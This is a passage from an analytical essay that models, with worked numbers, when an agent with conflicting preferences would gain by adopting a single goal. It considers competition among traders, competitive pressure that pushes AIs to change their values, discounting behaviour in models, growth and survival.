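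Even a mistaken investor can end up richer by spending less. Suppose Nora spends 5% of her money after each toss on things she enjoys, and Sam spends only 1%. In an average round, Sam's bad bets multiply his wealth relative to hers by about 0.98, but his lower spending multiplies it by about 1.04. His wealth therefore grows by about 2% per toss relative to hers, and he eventually owns nearly everything.

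But Nora may have the better life. She has less money partly because she spent it on what she cares about, so an agent's survival doesn't show that it wastes less, by its own values, than its competitors do.

### When traders compete for the same victim

Competition among traders can protect an inconsistent agent. The creature that sells a red ball for 10 blue ones and buys it back for 15 loses 5 blue balls per round to a lone dealer. A second dealer could win its business by buying the red ball for 11 and selling it back for 14, which would cut the loss to 3. If the dealers keep undercutting each other, the loss falls until it just covers their costs. The creature only has to compare offers, without changing its preferences.

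This protection fails if the dealers agree not to compete or the creature doesn't hear about the second offer. Competition also can't recover resources that are used up, such as the time the creature spends trading or the fuel the driver uses circling San Francisco Bay.

More traders also mean more people looking for the circle, as Omohundro expects adversaries to do. Suppose each trader independently has a 20% chance of finding it. The agent is in most danger when exactly one of them does, because that trader has no competition:

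| Number of traders | Nobody finds the circle | Exactly one does | Two or more do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 5 | 33% | 41% | 26% |
| 20 | 1% | 6% | 93% |

In this example, a few traders are more dangerous than either one or many. An agent with only a handful of rivals, all able to read its code, might be roughly in the position shown in the middle row. A shopper in a large city is probably closer to the last row, provided that shops really compete for her.

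### Goals chosen for their effect on others

Competition may also influence which goal an agent adopts. Miller and colleagues argue that an AI would change its utility function if other agents could see the change and would treat it better as a result.

For example, suppose an AI promises to reward Alice if she helps it. Once she has helped, it has nothing to gain by rewarding her. She can foresee this, so she doesn't help. If the AI visibly changes itself so that it strongly dislikes breaking promises, she can trust it, and it does better even by its old values. It gives up only a little of what it wanted, and it does so only because it needs her help.

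The sacrifice could become much larger in what they call a hyper-competitive environment, which has four features:

- Many AIs compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
- An AI that is slightly less competitive than its neighbors dies.
- All of them have the same technology.
- They don't coordinate to reduce the competition.

Suppose the AIs choose allies every day, and each prefers the ally that cares most about treating allies well. If every AI gives this goal 50% of the weight in its utility function, an AI that gives it 51% has an advantage. The others have to match it, and then one of them raises the weight to 52%. The competition ends only when the AIs have given up nearly everything else they cared about. Miller and colleagues compare this to firms in a perfectly competitive market, which compete away all their profits.

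This would raise the consolidation loss, because the agent can't choose the goal that preserves the most of what it values. In the earlier example, an agent with ten equal values and square-root returns could keep 32% by devoting all its resources to one of them. Suppose competition instead forces it to spend 95% of its resources on pleasing allies, which it never valued for its own sake. If it divides the rest evenly among its ten old values, it keeps about 22%, or 10% if only 1% of its resources remain.

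Under this kind of competition, an agent loses by adopting a single goal, but it would lose more by refusing, because it would die and achieve nothing further.

Miller and colleagues say this outcome is only a possibility. The AIs might agree to limit how much of their old values they give up, just as Alice's two sides would both gain by spending less on their fight. As with Alice's two sides, the agreement would be fragile because each AI could gain by breaking it. Cheating would be somewhat harder for the AIs, because an AI benefits from changing its goals only if someone can see the change. But it might be able to show the change to one neighbor and hide it from the rest.

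There may also be no single best goal. If aggressive agents do well against passive ones but ruin each other, a population could settle into a mixture of the two.

Alliances can preserve an agent's values as well as erode them. Suppose two equally rich AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks, agree to value both equally. The first now spends half its resources on thumbtacks, but the second spends half on paperclips, so paperclips get as much as before. If the alliance also keeps them from fighting, both goals gain. If we counted only the paperclips the first AI makes itself, its retained share would look like only 50%.

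### Losses that recur, compound or fade

A longer future doesn't affect every loss in the same way. Suppose an agent starts with $1,000, which would grow by 5% a year if it wasted nothing, and its conflicts cost it $10 in the first year. The table shows three ways this could continue, ignoring interest on the lost money in the first and third rows:

| Pattern | Total lost after 1 year | After 10 years | After 100 years |
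|---|---|---|---|
| It loses $10 every year | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Its wealth grows by 4% a year instead of 5% | $10 | $149 | about $81,000 |
| Its yearly loss halves as it learns | $10 | $20 | $20 |

The driver who goes round the bay once a month has a recurring loss, which compounds if he would have invested the fuel money. Human-Alice and the werewolf also have a compounding loss if they fight over income they could have invested. Someone who expects to live for centuries should therefore worry about small conflicts over investment, even if she can ignore equally small conflicts over lunch.

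The student with the two bets fits the last row if she learns quickly. But an agent whose project takes twenty years may repeat the same mistake in several others before it finds out how the first one ends.

Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of the error as tasks got longer, and they point out that variance usually builds up unless something corrects it. But its share might not keep growing, because even a slight steady bias can eventually do more harm than a lot of randomness. Suppose each step adds an independent random error with a variance of 1 and a steady push of 0.1 in the wrong direction. After 100 steps, the variance and the squared bias are both 100. After 1,000 steps, the variance is 1,000 but the squared bias is 10,000.

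### Earlier and later selves

A longer future also gives an agent more chances to reverse its own preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and some other amount after a delay of 1 to 60 months. An agent that discounts exponentially reduces the value of money by the same percentage for each month of delay, so the passage of time never reverses its preference between two payments. As models became more capable, exponential discounting fitted their answers less well, and hyperbolic discounting, which allows such reversals, fitted them better.

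Suppose an agent values an amount due in t months at

amount / (1 + 0.1t)

The agent prefers $1,000 today to $1,080 in a month, which it values at about $982. But if both payments are a year further away, it values the $1,000 at about $455 and the $1,080 at about $470, so it prefers to wait. A trader could charge it $5 now to switch to the later payment and another $5 in a year to switch back. It would end up with the original $1,000 payment, having paid the trader $10.

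The study doesn't show that models would do this, because they answered separate questions about delays and no time passed between a plan and the moment to carry it out. Still, its results are a reason to doubt that greater ability removes every kind of conflict, particularly for agents that make plans over several years.

The consolidation loss also depends on how long the successor lasts. A student who thinks only about her exams for a week can see her friends afterwards, but if she thinks only about work for ten years, she may lose those friends.

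A long future also gives an agent more chances to change its goals again. Miller and colleagues imagine that the paperclip and thumbtack AIs, now allied, meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens them with war unless they adopt its values. They agree because, by their shared values, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace would outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The AI that originally wanted paperclips has now willingly accepted two changes to its values, and it wants to get rid of paperclips.

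The agent could have prevented this by adding a condition to the first change that it would change its goals again only if the new change was also acceptable under its original utility function. But an ally might trust it less if its old goals could still block later changes. The more firmly an agent protects its original values, the less it can gain by promising to give some of them up.

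## When the balance would tip

A simple model can show how much an agent would have to lose through its conflicting preferences before adopting a single goal would leave it better off. The model's numbers are invented, but it shows which quantities matter and how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

Let k be the retained share. An agent that doesn't adopt a single goal can still partly repair its inconsistent preferences where that is worth the effort, so we should compare the single-goal successor with the agent after its best partial repair.

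### When conflict wastes a fixed share

Suppose that even after these repairs, conflict wastes a share w of the value the agent could produce. If its resources could produce R, the agent gets (1 − w)R and its successor would get kR. Consolidation pays only if

w > 1 − k

R cancels out, so a billionaire and a pensioner with the same w and k should make the same choice. Power affects the decision only by changing w or k.

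If k is one half, an agent gains by consolidating only if conflict wastes more than half of its output. An agent that wastes 60% gets 40 out of a possible 100, and would get 50 by consolidating. But if a rule against reversing its own decisions cut the waste to 10%, the agent would get 90 and keep all its values. A shopper whose conflicts waste 1% would gain by consolidating only if k were above 99%.

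Even an all-out fight between an agent's parts may not be enough to make a single goal better. In a Tullock contest for 100 units of a resource, two equal parts each spend 25. If the contest divides the resource in proportion to spending, each part receives 50 and has 25 left after subtracting what it spent. If value grows with the square root of resources, each part gets a value of √25 = 5, for a total of 10. A successor that gave all 100 units to one part would also get √100 = 10.

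The result is the same for any number of equal parts. Ten parts would each spend 9 to receive 10, leaving 1 each and a total value of 10. The agent is therefore indifferent between consolidating and letting its parts compete without restraint. It does better than either if the parts agree to spend even slightly less. If the two parts each cut their spending from 25 to 20, the total rises to about 11.

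This result depends on diminishing returns. If value grew in proportion to resources and both parts counted equally, the successor would lose nothing by serving only one of them. Ending the conflict between them would then double the agent's output.

### When conflict slows growth

An agent that wastes money it would have invested falls further behind every year. Suppose the successor's resources grow at a rate g and the conflicted agent's at g − d. Both start with one unit, growth is continuous, and value is proportional to the resources they have at the end. After T years, the successor has produced k × e^(gT) and the conflicted agent e^((g − d)T). Consolidation pays if

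T > ln(1/k) / d

The growth rate g has dropped out, so only the difference in growth matters. The table shows how many years consolidation takes to pay:

| Retained share | Conflict slows growth by 1% a year | Conflict slows growth by 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 | 105 |
| 50% | 69 | 693 |
| 10% | 230 | 2,303 |
| 0% | Never | Never |

If the successor's resources grow 1% a year faster than the agent's, the ratio between them doubles every 69 years. A successor that retains half the value catches up in 69 years, and one that retains a tenth catches up in about 230. If a partial repair cuts the difference to 0.1%, these times become ten times as long.

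In the model, consolidation would come out ahead after about 1,400 years even if the successor retained only a millionth of the value, but if it retained nothing, no amount of growth would help. A patient agent would therefore have to know whether its single goal is almost worthless or completely worthless by its present standards, and it could hardly be confident of that. These strange implications are a reason to check how much the result depends on the assumption that resources grow forever and never become less useful.

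### Limits to growth and diminishing returns

The next table changes one assumption at a time. In every row, k is one half, the successor grows at 5% a year, and conflict initially slows the agent's growth to 4%.

| Change to the model | When consolidation pays |
|---|---|
| None | After 69 years |
| The agent values what it produces every year, not only at the end | After about 90 years |
| Value grows with the square root of resources | After 139 years |
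| Each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value | Never |
| Resources can't exceed 1,000 times the starting amount | Between years 69 and 155 only |
| The slowdown halves every ten years as the agent learns | Never |

When each doubling adds the same value, the successor doubles its resources five times while the conflicted agent doubles them four times. The successor's extra doubling doesn't make up for losing half the value of all five. Consolidation would be worthwhile only if k were above 80%, and waiting longer wouldn't change that threshold.

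A limit on resources makes the advantage of consolidation temporary. The successor reaches the limit after about 138 years and stops growing, while the conflicted agent keeps growing. By year 155, the conflicted agent has half as many resources as the successor and produces as much value. By year 173, it has reached the limit too and produces twice as much value as the successor. An agent that cares about the very long run may therefore have less reason to consolidate than one that cares about the next century.

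If the agent learns, its total slowdown never exceeds what it would accumulate in 20 years at the original rate. Its resources never fall below 82% of the successor's, so a successor that retains only half the value can't overtake it.

### When every value wants more resources

The slowdown may also be close to zero while the agent is growing. A woman who wants to build a concert hall and endow a hospital needs money for both. Her aims conflict over how to spend the money, but both give her reason to earn it, so she can postpone the conflict until she is rich. If she committed to one aim at the start, she would lose the other and might not get rich any faster.

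This works only for values that can wait. She can save for a hospital for forty years, but if she ignores her friends for that long, she can't expect them to be there when she retires.

Economic theory also gives a reason to doubt that the truce will last. *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict* (Delgado-Vega and Lee, 2024) models two parties who share a pie. In each period, each can either make the pie bigger or try to take a larger share. If both try to take more, their shares stay the same and the pie doesn't grow.

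Suppose each party owns half the pie and can either add one unit to it or take 2 percentage points of it from the other. Adding a unit gains a party half a unit, while taking 2 points gains it about 0.2 units when the pie has 10 units and about 1 unit when the pie has 50. Once the pie has more than about 24 units, each party does better in the short run by trying to take more.

Delgado-Vega and Lee prove that parties don't keep cooperating for the sake of future growth, however much they care about the future. A party that takes more can defend its gain forever. That gain rises with the size of the pie, but the amount of growth still to come doesn't, so at some size a party would rather take more than keep cooperating. Both parties can foresee this, so the promise of later cooperation can't keep them from fighting earlier. Growth eventually stops, and the parties fight over their shares from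 then on.

For a single agent, this suggests that values that work together while the agent is poor may conflict once it is rich. However, the result depends on each contribution adding a fixed amount to the pie. If a contribution instead added 5%, a party with half the pie would gain 2.5% of the pie by contributing and 2% by taking, whatever the pie's size, so it would never be tempted to take in the short run.

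The temptation also has a remedy other than consolidation. Delgado-Vega and Lee note that cooperation may require institutions that limit the parties' ability to increase their shares as the total grows. For a single agent, a compromise utility function with fixed weights would do this. The woman could decide now that the hospital will get 60% of whatever she earns and the concert hall 40%. She would probably find this split easier to settle on before she is rich than afterwards.

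### When rivals might eliminate the agent

An agent that doesn't survive can't produce anything, so it may have to give up some of its values to protect the rest. Suppose the agent would survive with probability p if it consolidated and q if it made its best partial repair. If it produces nothing when it is eliminated, consolidation pays if

p × k > q

Suppose k is one half and consolidation would raise the chance of survival to 90%. The successor's expected value is 45% of what the agent could produce if it were sure to survive. If the agent has a 60% chance of surviving without consolidation, it should keep its values. If it has only a 30% chance, it should consolidate, unless a partial repair could raise that chance above 45%.

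This formula doesn't include time, so a single dangerous week could justify consolidation. If the danger recurs, its effect compounds like that of slower growth. If the successor has a 99% chance of surviving each year and the agent has a 98% chance, a successor that retains half the value is worth more in expectation after about 68 years.

The formula also assumes that all value is lost if the agent is eliminated. Its rivals may do some of what it wanted, for example by keeping its hospital open. Let m be the share of the value they would produce with its resources. The condition becomes

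p × k + (1 − p) × m > q + (1 − q) × m

In the case with survival chances of 90% and 30%, consolidation is worthwhile only if m is below 25%. If an agent's rivals share many of its values, it has less reason to sacrifice those values to outlast its rivals.

The agent may not be free to choose a goal that both helps it survive and preserves half of what it values. *On Evolved Values*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that selection shapes the values of biological or artificial descendants wherever the environment allows enough selection. For example, selection would favor descendants who pleased the mob if mobs punished dissent, or those who gained influence over a strong world government if it controlled who could reproduce.

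Every candidate goal therefore has its own p and k. Suppose a goal the agent likes retains 50% of the value and gives the agent a 50% chance of survival, while the goal of pleasing the mob retains 5% and gives it a 90% chance. The expected values are 25% and 4.5%. If the agent has a 30% chance of surviving as it is, its expected value is 30%, so it shouldn't adopt either goal.

### An agent without rivals

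An agent that controlled all the world's resources would have no rivals to outlast and no traders to exploit its inconsistent preferences, so only internal conflict could give it a reason to adopt a single goal.

Suppose an agent has ten equal values, and what it achieves for each grows with the square root of the resources it spends. Giving everything to one value would achieve about 32% of what an even split would achieve without conflict. Consolidation is therefore better only if the agent loses more than 90% of its resources to conflict between its values. At exactly 90%, each value would get a hundredth of the total resources and achieve a tenth of what it would with all of them, so the ten together would match giving everything to one.

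This agent can also spend a long time on partial repairs and lose little by it. The expansion of the universe shrinks the volume it could ever reach by only about one part in 5 billion a year. If it spent a thousand years working out a compromise before it set out into space, it would lose about one part in 5 million of that volume. If it adopted a single goal instead, it would lose two thirds of the value of everything it reached.

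An agent's parts, like human-Alice and the werewolf, may be unable to keep a truce because no outside authority could enforce it. That would strengthen the case for consolidating them under a single goal, although consolidation would also need to be enforced.

### One agent among many equals

An agent with 1% of the world's resources is in nearly the opposite position. If the other agents divide their resources evenly among the same ten values, k is about 98%. Consolidation is then worthwhile if the agent's conflicts still waste more than about 2% after partial repairs, which is by far the easiest threshold to meet.

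How much is lost when an agent adopts a single goal depends on whether other agents adopt the same one. If all hundred agents chose the same goal, each might expect to lose 2% of the value of its own contribution, but together they would lose 68% of the value of the world's resources. If ten agents specialized in each value instead, they would lose nothing, because together they can serve many values as well as generalists can. Selection of the kind described in *On Evolved Values* makes dividing the values this way harder, because it can push every agent towards the same goal.

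The agent's conflicts may also waste very little, since a market with many traders can protect it from money pumps. Laibson and Yariv's *Safety in Markets* (2007) shows that in a competitive market no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with. This holds even if her preferences are non-standard and she is wrong about how she will behave later, although a monopolist could exploit her. The result assumes that the total value of her life is the sum of separate values for each period.

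Trading costs weaken this protection. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) say that when trading is costly, series of trades that lose money overall are plausible only if people misjudge their own future behavior. Suppose a man pays a $20 booking fee for a holiday, changes his mind, and pays $20 to cancel. If he had foreseen this, he could have kept the $40. An agent in such a market may therefore need to predict its own behavior better, which doesn't require it to give up any of its values.

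Even in a competitive market, people with non-standard preferences end up with different outcomes from other people. Someone who never loses money in a trade might still save far less for old age than she had planned.

If rivals can eliminate the agent and k is 98%, consolidation is just justified when it raises the agent's chance of survival from 88% to 90%. This assumes that the agent's resources produce nothing of value after it is gone. If the survivors inherit those resources and care about the same ten things, almost nothing the agent values is lost when it is eliminated, so it has little reason to change in order to survive.

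### An agent with a short task

Suppose an AI system has a week to organize a conference. If conflicts among its preferences slow its growth by 1% a year, they leave it about 0.02% behind after a week. Faster growth would make consolidation worthwhile only if k were above 99.98%.

Waste during the task could matter much more. The system is looking for a hotel that is both cheap and central, and it switches from one hotel to another and back, paying a $500 cancellation fee each time. The two fees waste 10% of its $10,000 budget. If it chose on price alone, it would stop switching, but it might book a hotel two hours from the conference. A rule against cancelling a booking without new information would save most of the fees and still let it consider both price and location.

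Changing its goals also takes time and resources, and the system has only a week to recover them. The earlier $50 repair took fifty days to pay for itself, so it wouldn't be worth making for one conference. If the change lasts longer than the task, the sacrifice does too. For example, if caring only about price saves the system 10% this week but loses it 30% of the value of every later task, the system is worse off by the end of the second week.

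A short task can justify consolidation if the agent's survival depends on the task. A small company that will run out of money on Friday may have to take the only contract available, even if it must abandon its other aims to do so. But if the company can return to those aims on Monday, it hasn't consolidated.

### The inputs nobody has measured

To apply these formulas to a real agent, we would need to know its retained share, the share of output its conflicts waste or how much they slow its growth, its chances of survival with and without consolidation, and how much partial repairs would help. Nobody has measured these. Bales doesn't quantify the drawbacks or benefits of complete consistency. The shopping studies give rough estimates of waste in one kind of spending, but we can't infer from them whether a conflict slows an agent's growth or threatens its survival.

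The effect on growth, d, matters especially because an error in it changes the threshold in proportion. If k is one half and d could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, consolidation might take from 69 to about 6,900 years to become worthwhile.

An agent that doesn't know d also can't use its average estimate of d to find the threshold. Suppose it thinks d is equally likely to be 1% or zero. If d is zero, its conflicts don't slow its growth and it keeps up with the successor, so on average it always has more than half of the successor's resources. With k at one half, consolidation is therefore never the better choice, even though the average d of 0.5% would give a threshold of 139 years.

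If k is equally likely to be 50% or zero, the expected retained share is 25%. With d at 1%, consolidation then becomes the better choice on average after 139 years, but the agent would still have an even chance of losing everything it now values.

The agent could instead keep its values for, say, 20 years while it measures how much its conflicts slow its growth. If d is 1% and it then consolidates, it ends up with about 18% less than if it had consolidated at once. If d is zero, it has avoided giving up half of what it values for no benefit.
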